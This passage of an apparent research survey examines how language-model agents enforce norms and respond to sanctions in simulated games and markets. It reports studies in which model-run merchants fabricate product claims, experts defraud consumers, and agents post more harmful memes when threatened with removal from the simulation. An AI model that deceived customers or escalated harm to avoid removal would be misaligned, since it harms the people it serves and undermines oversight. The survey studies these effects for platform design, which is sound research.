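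Harvest still doesn't separate the two ways reputation could influence agents, as a direct reward and through how others treat them. Agents again received their reputation as reward, and every version of the program calculated it from the whole population's opinions, even when agents exchanged none. A cleaner test would let agents see one another's reputations without rewarding them for their own, so that any restraint they learned would have to come from how others treated them.

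The learning agents in these studies come to respond to sanctions through extensive training. In Harvest, population-wide gossip overtook the narrower forms only after about 5,000 episodes. The designer of a real market couldn't allow thousands of rounds of theft while sellers learned not to steal, and so would have to train the agents beforehand. Their restraint would then depend on whether the market's sanctions resembled those in training.

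## Language-model agents as enforcers

A language model has already learned from text how people treat cheats, so it may punish or report one in its first round in a market. An agent that learns by trial and error needs repeated penalties to learn even that theft is unprofitable. Researchers have mostly tested language models with games from earlier experiments on people, to see whether the models accept a loss to enforce a norm and whether they pick the right target.

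Even a single model's willingness to punish can vary with the options it has. When GPT-4o could only punish a selfish player or do nothing, it gave up some of its own payoff to punish every time. When it could also hand out rewards, it almost never punished.

### Punish or do nothing

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, gave 1,017 people and 4,068 language-model agents the same 60 decisions. In each one, a divider splits 30 points with a partner, either evenly or in the divider's favour, up to 20 against 10. An onlooker with 10 points can pay to wipe out the divider's earnings. The price ranges from 0 to 9 points, and each combination of split and price appears once, with a new pair of players each time. The agents ran on GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and two *reasoning models*, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which work through many intermediate steps before answering. The researchers collected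 the models' answers in June and July 2025.

People punished more as the split became less equal, and less as the price of punishing rose. The models punished more often than people did, and their response depended mostly on whether the split was equal, not on how unequal it was. They mostly accepted even splits, but their rate of punishment jumped at 16–14 and then stayed about the same up to 20–10.

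The price of punishing also affected the models' decisions less than people's. Liu and colleagues trained a program to predict each decision and measured how much each piece of information contributed to its predictions. Price contributed 31% for people and between 11% and 28% for the models. GPT-3.5 even punished more when punishing cost more.

The models therefore punished the right players, but punishment like this gives a violator little reason to take less. If onlookers treat 16–14 just like 20–10, a divider that hopes to escape punishment might as well take 20. The game explains part of the pattern, because onlookers couldn't impose a small fine for a small excess, whereas Fehr and Fischbacher's onlookers could. The costs were also trivial, since nine points were worth about one US cent to a person and nothing to a program. An agent with a real budget might care more about the cost.

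Before each decision, the agents also rated how pleasant and how intense their feelings about the split were. When the researchers left this question out, both people and models punished less, and the effect was larger for three of the four models than for people. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models use something like emotion to decide. A more cautious explanation is that punishment fits better with the preceding text once a model has written down a strongly negative rating.

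*Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025) repeated Jordan and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4o. In this version, the onlooker could pay $2 to take $6 from a player who had kept all of $10, and then played the trust game with a new partner. Every agent punished when the prompt gave it no persona. Among Jordan's human participants, 41% punished when that was their only way to show their character.

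To get more varied behaviour, Cross and colleagues gave each agent a *persona*, a description of a person's background and personality, and asked it how it weighed fairness against its own payoff. They also asked each agent what kind of person its partner was. With both changes, 64.8% of agents punished when the next partner would learn of their choice, and 48.9% when the choice would stay private.

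Jordan's experiment had no private condition. Cross and colleagues interpret the 16-point fall as the share of punishment that comes from concern for reputation. That interpretation is reasonable for GPT-4o with these prompts, but the fall is weak evidence about people, because the researchers had added prompts until the agents reproduced results Jordan had already published.

With the partner prompt, partners entrusted 50% of their money to onlookers who had punished and 41% to those who had not. Without it, they made almost no distinction between the two. In a market of such agents, a good record as an enforcer might therefore earn nothing unless the prompt reminded buyers to consider it.

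### When agents can also reward

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) repeats the experiment by Gürerk and colleagues with seven agents at a time, all running on the same model. In each of 15 rounds, an agent first chooses between a group with sanctions and one without, then decides how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The program multiplies the contributions by 1.6 and shares the result equally within each group. Members of the group with sanctions can then spend up to 20 further tokens rewarding or punishing one another. Each token spent on a reward gives the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment takes away three.

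Each agent ends the round with 52 tokens if everyone contributes everything and nobody punishes, and with 40 if nobody contributes or punishes. The researchers ran the models between January and March 2025, and the table compares them with Gürerk's participants.

| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Share choosing the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Average payoff per round |
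|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (at the end) | 1.66 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high setting (one run) | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium setting | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low setting | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
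| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

Every model rewarded more than it punished, while people did the opposite. This doesn't look like a general reluctance to punish, because DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini punished readily in Liu and colleagues' game, as did GPT-4o in Cross and colleagues' game. However, onlookers could not reward anyone in either game.

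The ratio also depends on how many agents deserve punishment. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama never contributed 5 tokens or less, so they had few obvious free-riders to punish. In the o1-mini runs, agents contributed 5 tokens or less 69% of the time, but they mostly chose the group where nobody could punish them. A better test would be to place a programmed free-rider among the agents and count how many paid to punish it.

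Even so, agents that prefer rewards must spend more to deter free-riding. With all seven agents in one group, an agent that contributes 20 tokens gets 4.6 of them back, for a net loss of 15.4. If each of the other six would spend one token to punish a free-rider, the free-rider would lose 18 tokens, so contributing would be the better choice. Once every agent expects this, nobody has to spend anything. With rewards, each of the six would have to send every full contributor about 2.6 tokens more than it would send a free-rider, in every round.

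Rewards only move tokens from one agent to another, while each token spent on punishment reduces the group's total by four. Agents running GPT-4o earned the most, although agents running three other models contributed more. Agents running o3-mini at its high setting punished the most relative to how much they rewarded, and earned 37 tokens a round, less than they would have if nobody had contributed or punished. That figure comes from a single run of 15 rounds, and in experiments with people, fines also tend to look wasteful when the game is short.

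Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suspect that the models may not understand deterrence. They used GPT-4o to classify the agents' explanations. In the models whose cooperation grew or held up, 31% of the explanations for rewarding and punishing mentioned a wish to avoid retaliation or punishment. Fear of revenge made little sense in this game because the program gave agents new labels every round, so nobody could single out a punisher. The models may have carried that fear over from humans.

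The paper's title refers to its other main finding, that the reasoning models cooperated less. The averages in the table support this, but the evidence that reasoning caused it is mixed. When o3-mini's reasoning setting was raised from low to high, so that it reasoned for longer, its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 12.6. The share of very low contributions also rose, from 7% to 30%, so longer reasoning seems to have made its behaviour more extreme.

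The choice of group is also hard to interpret. As the researchers describe the rules, only members of the group with sanctions receive the 20 extra tokens, and they keep any they don't spend. The reported payoffs suggest that the program credited the tokens to everyone. But an agent that took the description literally would have joined that group for the tokens, even if it never meant to sanction anyone.

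### Punishing the wrong agents

In a working draft, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) found that some models paid to punish the highest contributors, harming those who kept the norm. Teo tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from 2024, in the public goods game that Herrmann and his colleagues had run in sixteen cities. Groups of four play ten rounds, and each token contributed returns 0.4 tokens to every member. In one version, an agent can then pay one token to take three from another anonymously.

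The last column of the table below shows how much the punishment an agent received changed with each extra token it contributed. A positive number means higher contributors received more punishment.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Extra punishment per token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 |
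| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |

The option to punish lowered final contributions at every size, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. In the human data Teo uses for comparison, it raised them by about 12 tokens, from 3 to 15. This is partly because people almost stop contributing by the last round when nobody can punish them, whereas the models kept contributing, so fines had no such collapse to prevent. Herrmann's results also varied widely between cities, so a rise of 12 tokens is not a fixed human standard.

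At 1.5 billion parameters, punishment made agents lose much more by cooperating. An agent already loses 0.6 tokens on each token it contributes. If the last column counts punishment points, each of which removes three tokens, the agent lost almost 2 more tokens to punishment. An agent that responded to payoffs would have learned to contribute less.

The largest model mostly punished low contributors. By the same calculation, an agent that held back a token gained 0.6 but lost 0.75 to extra punishment, so contributing should have been slightly more profitable. Contributions still fell a little. Punishing the right agents was apparently not enough here, perhaps because the agents didn't notice such a small difference.

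Revenge seems a poor explanation for the agents' punishment of high contributors, though it probably explains some such punishment among people. Agents that had received more punishment in one round did not punish noticeably more in the next. Teo adds that the pattern was already present in the first round, before any agent could have had a grievance. That is true of the 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models, but the 7-billion-parameter model began by punishing low contributors and only later punished high ones. A small model may have given larger numbers to agents with larger contributions, as if it were awarding marks.

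Teo also tested the same sanction under four names, "deduction", "fee", "points" and "punishment", and used "deduction" for the main results. The name often affected contributions, but harsher words did not consistently lower them. With the 14-billion-parameter model, final contributions were 5.9 tokens when agents assigned "points" and 10.7 when they assigned "punishment". With "fee", the 7-billion-parameter model contributed 16.0 tokens, slightly more than without any punishment.

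Teo concludes that the sanction lowers cooperation because it is costly, not because of its name, but the tests can't establish this because they kept the cost fixed. Teo warns that the targeting results varied considerably with the wording and need replication. The program also recorded a zero whenever it couldn't read an agent's answer, so the agents may have punished more than was recorded.

### Enforcing on instruction

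A market designer can write the willingness to punish into the prompt instead of relying on what a model does unprompted, as Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) did in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*. Eight agents running on Llama 3 70B eat in two groups of four and split the bill within each group, so each agent is tempted to order the expensive meal and let the others share the cost. Some agents have instructions to order the cheap meal and punish anyone who doesn't. "Moralists" must also punish those who fail to punish, as in Axelrod's metanorm. Others cooperate but never punish, and still others order the expensive meal until someone punishes them.

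After each meal, an agent compares its payoff with that of a randomly chosen agent. It copies the other agent's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the other agent's lead. The probability is 88% for a lead of 2 and 50% for equal payoffs, so strategies that earn the same can replace each other by chance.

The agents chose meals exactly as instructed and were highly reliable in whom they punished. This shows that a model can enforce a norm when told to, including by punishing those who leave enforcement to others, but not that it would do so without instructions. Enforcement on instruction may be enough for the designer of a market. A short instruction could solve the second-order free-rider problem, as long as no owner has a reason to remove it from an agent's prompt.

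Leaving the size of the penalty to the model worked less well. When Warnakulasuriya and colleagues did not specify how much each side lost from punishment, agents that defected until punished came to dominate the population. In one of the two starting populations, they did so by the second meal. When the prompt set the loss at 1 for the punisher and at 3 or 6 for the target, strategies that included punishment displaced them. The researchers ran each of the six settings only once and call the results preliminary, but a designer would still do well to fix penalties in the rules.

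Norms can also be vague. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, a 2026 conference paper by Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, agents write their own. They share a renewable resource, such as fish, and choose how much effort to put into harvesting it. At the end of each round, every agent proposes a norm in ordinary language and the group votes on which to adopt. An agent then sees what a few randomly chosen peers have recently done and earned, and decides which of them to punish, if any. Punishing reduces the wealth of both the punisher and the punished, and an agent whose wealth falls below zero starves and leaves the game.

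In a version with simple programmed agents, a violation is any harvest above a numerical limit. The language-model agents have no such limit and judge compliance from the wording of the norm. If the group adopts a norm such as "harvest moderately", two honest agents can disagree about whether a third has broken it. This recreates the problem of private opinions from the models of indirect reciprocity and makes misdirected punishment hard to count. Gupta and colleagues report that language models differed systematically in how well they formed norms and sustained cooperation.

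An agent usually gives up less by reporting a cheat than by punishing one. Cross and colleagues also had GPT-4o agents play the gossip game of Feinberg and colleagues. Contributions rose when agents could send notes about one another, much as they had with people. But the notes were free and anonymous, so the result doesn't show whether an agent would report a cheat that could retaliate or one whose business it needed.

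### Prompts, personas and remembered experiments

The gossip game also shows how easily a change of prompt can change the result. With just personas and the question about partners, gossip raised contributions, but the option to exclude someone did not raise them further. Exclusion helped, as it had with people, only after Cross and colleagues asked each agent for the best way to maximise its long-term earnings. When they asked about feelings instead, agents contributed less with exclusion than with gossip alone.

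Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues checked their results by rewriting the game as a story about a community project and running it once each with Llama and o1-mini. Llama still contributed almost everything and o1-mini still contributed much less, so they consider the findings robust. But o1-mini free-rode much less often in the new version, with very low contributions falling from 69% to 46% of its decisions.

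Alternatively, the models may be repeating what they have read about these experiments. Guzman Piedrahita's standard prompt tells agents that they are in a "public goods game", a phrase that appears in a large research literature. Gupta and colleagues withhold the formula that links actions to payoffs because, they argue, a model that is shown exactly how actions lead to rewards may retrieve a familiar strategy instead of working one out.

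Teo found some support for this in versions of the game without punishment. The largest model contributed between 1.8 and 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it had a known one. But when Teo told the model that the current round was the last, it almost always contributed as much as before, even though holding back could no longer have consequences. Teo argues that the model recognises the type of game and retrieves a suitable response, without working through its own position.

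Memory of published results doesn't explain all of the models' behavior, however. If the models had simply reproduced those results, they would have punished more than they rewarded in Gürerk's game and contributed much more in Herrmann's when others could punish them, but they did neither. Memory better explains their behavior in the onlooker games. The best-known finding from those games is that people pay to punish unfairness, and a model that had learned only this might punish at almost any price.

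Personas are less likely to explain why models punish. GPT-4o punished every time without a persona and less often with one. Liu and colleagues gave each agent the age, gender and psychological test scores of one of their human participants. The agents then behaved more like people, but they still punished more often and were less sensitive to price. Personas mostly add variety, which is useful for imitating a human sample but would make enforcement in a market less predictable, unless every agent had the same persona.

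Most of these models are also well behind current ones. GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 date from 2024, and the newest model in Liu and colleagues' study is a version of DeepSeek-R1 from May 2025. It is hard to say how later models will have changed. In the onlooker game, reasoning models weighed the price of punishing more like people did, which suggests more restrained enforcement. In the group game, some of them free-rode and avoided the group that could punish them. Designers would need to test the exact model and prompt they plan to use, with staged violations and some agents that contribute more than the rest, to see whether the model punishes the cheats but not the generous agents.

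## How language-model agents respond to reputational loss and removal

In most games where language models act as enforcers, researchers test only whether a model will punish a cheat. In other experiments, the model itself is penalized, as a seller whose rating falls or a poster whose post a moderator deletes, and researchers record what it does next. A fall in violations doesn't by itself show deterrence, so researchers also need to know which agents changed their behavior and what those agents knew at the time.

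### Agents that rate one another

In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) built RepuNet, a reputation system that runs entirely on prompts. In the main experiments, 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini met in pairs over many rounds. The researchers described ten as self-interested and ten as altruistic, and no agent had links to others at the start.

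After a meeting, each agent writes a short assessment of its partner and gives it a score from −1 to 1, taking its earlier opinion into account. It also writes an assessment of itself, based on how others are likely to see it. It then decides whether to make or keep a link to the partner, which affects whom it meets later. If the partner's behaviour pleased or annoyed it enough, it can also gossip about the partner to an agent of its choice. The listener judges how credible the gossip is, partly from the gossiper's reputation, and revises its opinion of the target. It may then cut its link to the target, but it can't make a new link to an agent it has never met.

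Ren and colleagues tried this in three scenarios. The first was a prisoner's dilemma. In the second, agents decided whether to join a voluntary energy-saving programme that inconvenienced them but helped the community. In the third, the investment scenario, one agent proposed how to split the returns on another agent's money. After the proposer received the money, it doubled, and the proposer could keep to the proposal or break it. The table gives the share of cooperative outcomes in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

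| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy programme | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputations but no gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

The prisoner's dilemma gave similar results with two other models. Cooperation rose from 10% to 95% with Qwen3 Plus and from 25% to 95% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

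Gossip contributed only 2 to 4 percentage points of RepuNet's effect. Without gossip, an agent knows only how others have treated it, so most of the effect doesn't depend on third parties sharing information. With 20 agents and many rounds, agents can learn a good deal from their own dealings. Gossip would matter more in a market with thousands of sellers, but these agents might give buyers little warning about dishonest ones. About 90% of their gossip in the energy scenario was positive, whereas the people in Feinberg and colleagues' experiment mostly gossiped about free-riders.

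### Deterrence or sorting

RepuNet's agents formed clusters of cooperators and left agents with poor reputations on the edge of the network. This sorting could raise the cooperation rate by itself if isolated defectors play fewer games. Ren and colleagues also found that agents with better reputations cooperated more, but this doesn't show that reputation caused the cooperation, because agents based reputations on one another's conduct.

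The energy programme is more informative because each agent decides for itself whether to join, so losing links doesn't remove it from the count. A rate of 85% means 17 of the 20 agents joined on average. Even if every altruistic agent joined, about seven of the ten self-interested agents must have joined too. Without RepuNet, only about four of the 20 joined, so most of the altruistic agents also stayed out. Sorting can't explain a difference that large, so many agents must have behaved differently because of RepuNet.

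It is less clear that they did so to avoid losing partners. An agent gets the same benefit from staying out of the energy programme whether or not it has links, so it loses little by being excluded. More likely, writing about reputation changed how the agents approached the decision. An agent that has just described itself as a considerate neighbour may choose to act like one, and the agents without RepuNet wrote no such assessments. Liu and colleagues similarly found that models punished more after rating their own feelings.

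An experiment could separate these explanations by having agents write assessments of themselves and their partners that are never shown to anyone and don't affect links. Any cooperation that remained would come from the writing. The version without reputations doesn't separate the explanations, because it removes both kinds of assessment.

### Buyers who return to dishonest sellers

RepuNet asks agents after each meeting whether they want to deal with that partner again. Buyers in an ordinary market have to think of asking this themselves, and they may care more about price. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) studied markets for *credence goods*, such as medical care and car repairs, where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs.

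In each market, four experts compete for four consumers, all running on GPT-5.1. Each consumer has a big or a small problem with equal probability, and only the expert can tell which. The cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only small problems, while the expensive one costs 6 and solves both. Solving the problem is worth 10 to the consumer. Without further rules, an expert can give the cheap treatment for a big problem, give the expensive one for a small problem, or charge for the expensive treatment after providing the cheap one.

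The market ran for 16 rounds. In some versions, consumers could recognise each expert and so avoid one that had cheated them. Recognition had small and inconsistent effects on honesty, often slightly reducing under-treatment and overcharging but increasing over-treatment. Experts without instructions to care about others kept trying to defraud consumers throughout. Consumers mostly entered the market when prices were low enough and paid little attention to the incentives those prices gave experts.

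Returning to a cheat can make sense. If an expert charges 3 and always gives the cheap treatment, the consumer's problem is solved half the time, so the consumer earns 5 − 3 = 2 on average, more than the 1.6 it gets by staying out. But an honest expert could charge 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one, make the same profit of 1, and leave the consumer with 5 on average. Consumers therefore lose a great deal by choosing a low price over honesty when an honest expert is available. If all four experts cheat in the same way, switching between them doesn't help.

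Reputation also had little chance to work in this experiment. Each consumer knew only its own history with an expert and couldn't warn the others, so no third party was involved. A consumer could notice an unsolved problem but might never discover that it had paid for treatment it didn't need. Erlei and Meub point out that standard theory predicts no effect of reputation because the game had a known last round. But they report that reputation helped human participants more consistently in comparable experiments.

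The experts' own goals made much more difference. Experts instructed to value total welfare rarely cheated. Those instructed to dislike unequal payoffs almost never under-treated anyone, but they over-treated more often. However, a platform can't count on such instructions if each seller's owner writes the prompt.

### A penalty based on complaints

If buyers don't act on dishonesty, the platform can lower the seller's rating itself, but it may not know which sellers are lying. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a penalty that uses only customers' complaints and tested it on language-model merchants that write product listings.

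Each merchant sees some of its product's true features and can add others to attract buyers. Merchants told to be honest still had fabrication rates of 63% to 80% under competitive pressure. The paper defines this rate as the share of added claims that are false, although its abstract describes the result as fabrication in a majority of listings. The competitive prompts partly contradicted the honesty instruction. One made beating competitors on attractiveness the merchant's "ONLY objective", and another included the instruction "Ignore generic disclaimers". The result shows that merchants often fabricate claims when a strong sales instruction conflicts with a request for honesty. This is a realistic worry, but the experiment doesn't show how often merchants would lie without the sales instruction.

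Yang and colleagues call their penalty CARP. After each round, it lowers the merchant's reputation by

c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ).

D is the share of customers who complain. Some satisfied customers complain by mistake, so the platform ignores complaints up to an allowance τ (tau), which was about 0.075 in the simulation. If D is below τ, the last term is zero and the merchant loses nothing. Above τ, the penalty grows in proportion to the excess, scaled by the constant c.

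The remaining term, 1 + λr, makes the penalty heavier for merchants with better reputations. Reputation r runs from 0 to 1, which merchants see as zero to five stars. Yang and colleagues assume that customers check a trusted merchant's claims less carefully, and so complain less often when it misleads them. In their simulation, a misled customer is 4.6 times as likely to complain about a zero-star merchant as about a five-star one. They therefore set λ to about 3.6, so that the penalty for the same excess of complaints is 1 + 3.6 = 4.6 times as large for a five-star merchant as for a zero-star one.

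For example, suppose that c = 1 and 17.5% of customers complain. The excess is 0.1, so a five-star merchant loses 0.46 of its reputation and falls to 2.7 stars. The formula would take 0.1 from a merchant with no stars, but that merchant's reputation can't fall any further, just as a fine can't take money from a merchant that has none.

The extra severity doesn't fully make up for the missing complaints, because the threshold τ is the same for everyone. A top-rated merchant draws fewer complaints for the same harm, so it can do more harm before the penalty starts. The value of λ comes from an assumption about how often customers miss a trusted seller's lies, which a real platform would need audits to measure.

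The allowance protects honest merchants well. They kept all their sales under CARP and 89% when Yang and colleagues removed the allowance. They kept 91% under a strong penalty proportional to all complaints, and 96% under each of three standard methods for scoring sellers or detecting changes in complaints.

### The penalty alone did not change the merchants

CARP can protect buyers even if a merchant keeps lying, because merchants with lower ratings sell less. To find out whether the penalty also made merchants more honest, Yang and colleagues ran the market for six rounds under four conditions. They tested two openly available models, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, and two closed ones, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They told every merchant in its prompt that sales depended on reputation, but not that false claims would lower it.

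| Condition | Penalty for complaints | Extra note to the merchant |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | None |
| B | No | General advice to review its work |
| C | Yes | General advice to review its work |
| D | Yes | Advice to reverse the change that preceded the loss |

Lying carried no penalty under A and B because the merchant's reputation could not fall. The general advice had almost no effect on fabrication. Merchants under C faced the penalty and could see their ratings and sales, but they lied about as much as merchants under B.

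Fabrication fell sharply only under condition D, where Yang and colleagues combined the penalty with a note they call SPARC. The program adds this note to the prompt after the merchant's reputation falls. In the version with memory, it stays there for the rest of the run. Compared with condition B, this version reduced fabrication by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two open models, and by 17 and 34 points for the two closed ones. In the version without memory, merchants went back to lying once their reputations recovered.

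Yang and colleagues conclude that the merchants became honest out of self-interest, because they lied when lying carried no penalty and held back when it reduced their sales. The note weakens that conclusion, because a merchant could remove its false claims by following the note's instructions. The note doesn't mention honesty, but it tells the merchant that its latest change caused the loss and that it should reverse that change. The version with memory also tells the merchant not to make the same change again.

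No condition gave merchants this note without a real penalty. Researchers could test the note's effect alone by falsely telling a merchant that its rating had fallen and checking whether it still removed its claims. Until then, the safest conclusion is that the two worked together, with the penalty determining when the note appeared and the note containing instructions for how to respond.

Explaining the rule in advance worked less well than SPARC. In another test, the prompt told merchants every round that false claims lead to complaints, lower reputation and fewer sales. Between 27% and 69% of their explanations mentioned removing a claim because it had hurt them, but fabrication stayed near 50%. With SPARC, 62% to 80% of explanations mentioned this, and fabrication fell to between 6% and 31%.

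Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to experiencing a loss rather than only reading about one. But merchants in both groups were subject to the penalty, and the two messages differed in content as well as timing. The rule described a danger, while SPARC identified a recent change and instructed the merchant to undo it. A fairer comparison would give the same specific instruction before and after a loss.

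A platform may do well to explain a penalty when it applies it, as some of the punishers in Villatoro and colleagues' simulation did. It could tell a seller which listing drew the complaints and which claim had just changed. But if it blamed the wrong change, an honest seller might remove a true and useful description.

The merchants were also poor at exploiting the allowance. Yang and colleagues told them that the platform forgave a small number of complaints and instructed them to stay just below the limit, but did not tell them what the limit was. Of the claims the merchants added, 47% to 77% were false. They misled far more customers than the best strategy would have, and lost reputation as a result. This makes the allowance harder to exploit, but also suggests that these models do not adjust their behaviour precisely to a penalty.

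### Does losing a post deter the agent that posted it?

CARP punishes a merchant through later sales. A platform can also impose a material penalty without excluding the agent, by deleting a post and taking points from whoever posted it. *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated social media market where language-model agents choose memes to post and earn points called karma. Some memes are harmful, for example because they mock a protected group or present a false claim as fact. The program removes 30% of the harmful memes agents post, and the prompt warns agents of this risk.

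Ten agents, each running on a different model, competed in a tournament. They chose a harmful meme 34.5% of the time after a round without a removal and 63.3% of the time after a round with one. Sakib and colleagues conclude that the penalty failed to deter the agents.

But the two groups of rounds contain different mixtures of agents. Gemma 3 27B chose harmful memes in 91.7% of rounds and GPT-5.1 in only 21.7%. Agents that post more harmful memes also lose more posts, so they make more of the decisions in the rounds after a removal. The rate of harmful choices would be higher in those rounds even if removal had no effect on any agent's behavior.

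The tournament standings allow a rough estimate of how much differences between models contribute to the gap. If each model always chose harmful memes at its usual rate, and its share of the rounds after removals matched its share of all removals, the harmful-meme rate would be about 50% after a removal and 45% after a clean round. Differences between models would then explain only about 5 of the 29 percentage points observed.

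However, the standings probably include removals unrelated to harm. The program also removed many of the memes agents posted in communities that ban memes. GPT-5.1 lost 18.3% of its posts, but a 30% removal rate on its harmful memes would account for only about 6.5%. If Sakib and colleagues' comparison counts only removals of harmful memes, the same calculation gives rates of about 60% and 44%. Differences between models would then explain more than half of the gap.

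The published figures don't show which estimate is closer, and they are slightly inconsistent. Removals occurred in about 19% of rounds, so the two rates in the comparison imply that 40% of choices were harmful overall, but the standings give an average of 46%. The difference may arise because the comparison covers only some of the agents or rounds.

The logs should allow a better comparison, because the program chooses at random which harmful memes to remove. Researchers could take every round in which a particular model posted a harmful meme and compare its next choice when the program removed the meme with its next choice when the meme stayed up. A lower rate of harmful posts after removal would show that losing the post made the model more careful, while a higher rate would suggest that punishment made its behaviour worse.

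### Changing the odds of removal

Sakib and colleagues also changed the risk itself, which avoids comparing different agents. They raised the removal rate for harmful memes from 30% to 50% and told the agents. The share of harmful choices rose from 30.3% to 36.4% under ordinary conditions, and from 40.4% to 42.6% when agents had to reach a karma target to stay in the game. Both increases could be due to chance, but the results make a fall of much more than 3 points unlikely.

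Lowering the rate from 30% to 20% had a clearer effect. Four models with a survival target chose harmful memes 8 to 17 points more often, while their choices under ordinary conditions hardly changed. The risk of removal therefore seems to restrain some agents under pressure, although raising it above 30% adds little.

The penalty was already large enough to deter an agent that knew the payoffs. A meme with a base value of b earns 6b if it stays up in a suitable community, and a removed harmful meme loses 4b. At a 30% removal rate, posting a harmful meme therefore earns an average of

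0.7 × 6b − 0.3 × 4b = 3b,

which is half of what a harmless meme with the same base value earns. The best harmless meme also had a higher expected payoff than the best harmful one in all 98 events.

The prompt told the agents the chance of removal, but they had to guess the size of the penalty and how much a particular meme was likely to earn. Sakib and colleagues think that models expect provocative posts to attract more votes. If so, stating the expected loss might deter such posts more than increasing the chance of removal, though Yang and colleagues' merchants responded only weakly when a prompt explained what they stood to lose by lying.

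The threat of exclusion had a stronger effect, but it led agents to make harmful choices more often. In a controlled comparison of three models, Sakib and colleagues added a rule that agents would leave the simulation if they missed a target of 50,000 karma. Harmful choices rose from 29.6% to 38.8%, even though harmful memes earned less karma on average. Without this rule, neither a higher target nor threatening language made a clear difference. Across all ten models, a fuller version of this survival pressure raised harmful choices by an average of 15 percentage points.

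These agents clearly responded to the prospect of removal from the market, but the rule would remove them for earning too little, regardless of what they posted. They apparently took more risks to avoid removal, much as a seller close to bankruptcy might cheat to stay in business. A platform that suspends agents for poor sales as well as for dishonesty could therefore weaken its own norms. The study didn't test a rule that removes agents for posting harmful memes, which would be a much better test of whether exclusion deters them.

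### What a public reprimand does for the victim

A sanction can also affect agents that have done nothing wrong. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) studied small societies of language-model agents in two groups with arbitrary names. The agents first shared points for ten rounds. In some later experiments, the program added a scripted history in which members of an agent's own group mistreated it, followed by one of four attempts to repair the damage.

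A public reprimand by the rest of the group repaired the damage from the betrayal better than an apology or restitution did. A reprimand shows that the other members reject what the offender did, while an apology comes only from the offender and restitution only compensates the victim. This fits the study's wider finding that agents treat others largely as they have seen their group treat others. For example, when Chen scripted a history of equal treatment, agents' favouritism towards their own group almost disappeared.

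The reprimand therefore seems to work as a norm signal. This suggests that a market platform could help keep a cheat's victim trading by publishing its decision against the cheat, even if it can't recover the victim's money. The evidence is limited because Chen tested each form of repair in a separate set of societies. The offenders also followed a script, so the experiment measures how the victim responds but can't show whether a reprimand would stop an offender from reoffending.

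Chen also tested whether agents judge a partner by its own record or by its group. When a member of the agent's own group had been stingy and a member of the other group generous, 11 of 15 OpenAI models favoured the generous one, while the four smallest favoured their own group. Buyers running on small models might therefore keep dealing with a dishonest seller because it belongs to their group, which would make exclusion less of a threat.

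When agents did hold back points from a group member who had behaved badly, they did not punish the rest of its group. This is fairer to the other members, but it gives them little reason to keep each other honest. If a company runs twenty selling agents and one of them steals, buyers that respond this way will avoid the thief and keep trading with the other nineteen.

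## Reputation, exclusion, fines and courts compared in one setting

Most studies of enforcement test one or two methods in their own game with their own agents, so a result for gossip in one study is weak evidence about fines in another. Three studies from 2026 keep the setting fixed and change the enforcement. The broadest is Ng and Shen's market simulation, which runs the same market with a public score, exclusion, fines, a court and several other arrangements.

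### How the market works

Each of the 18 agents runs on DeepSeek-V3 and can make only one of the three goods. It loses 1 unit of utility for each item it makes and gains 3 for each item of the other two goods it consumes. It gains nothing from consuming its own good, so it has to trade. An agent that makes two items and swaps each for one it needs gains 6 − 2 = 4 units in a round. A fifth of any leftover stock spoils before the next round. Each agent can deal only with its seven to nine neighbours.

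The temptation to steal is fairly small. A thief gets the item it wanted and keeps its own, so it saves about 1, the cost of making another. An honest swap is worth 3 − 1 = 2 to each side, so a thief ends up worse off if the theft loses it even one later swap that it can't replace.

Even in Ng and Shen's baseline condition, "communication only", each agent sees its history with every past partner, reads public warnings and can refuse any offer. The baseline therefore already includes informal reputation and a mild form of exclusion. The other seven conditions each add something to it.

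| Condition | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Global reputation | A public score for every agent |
| Network rewiring | The public score, and the power to cut links and request new ones |
| Contracts | Two agents can sign an agreement to deliver, and whoever breaks it pays the other 6 |
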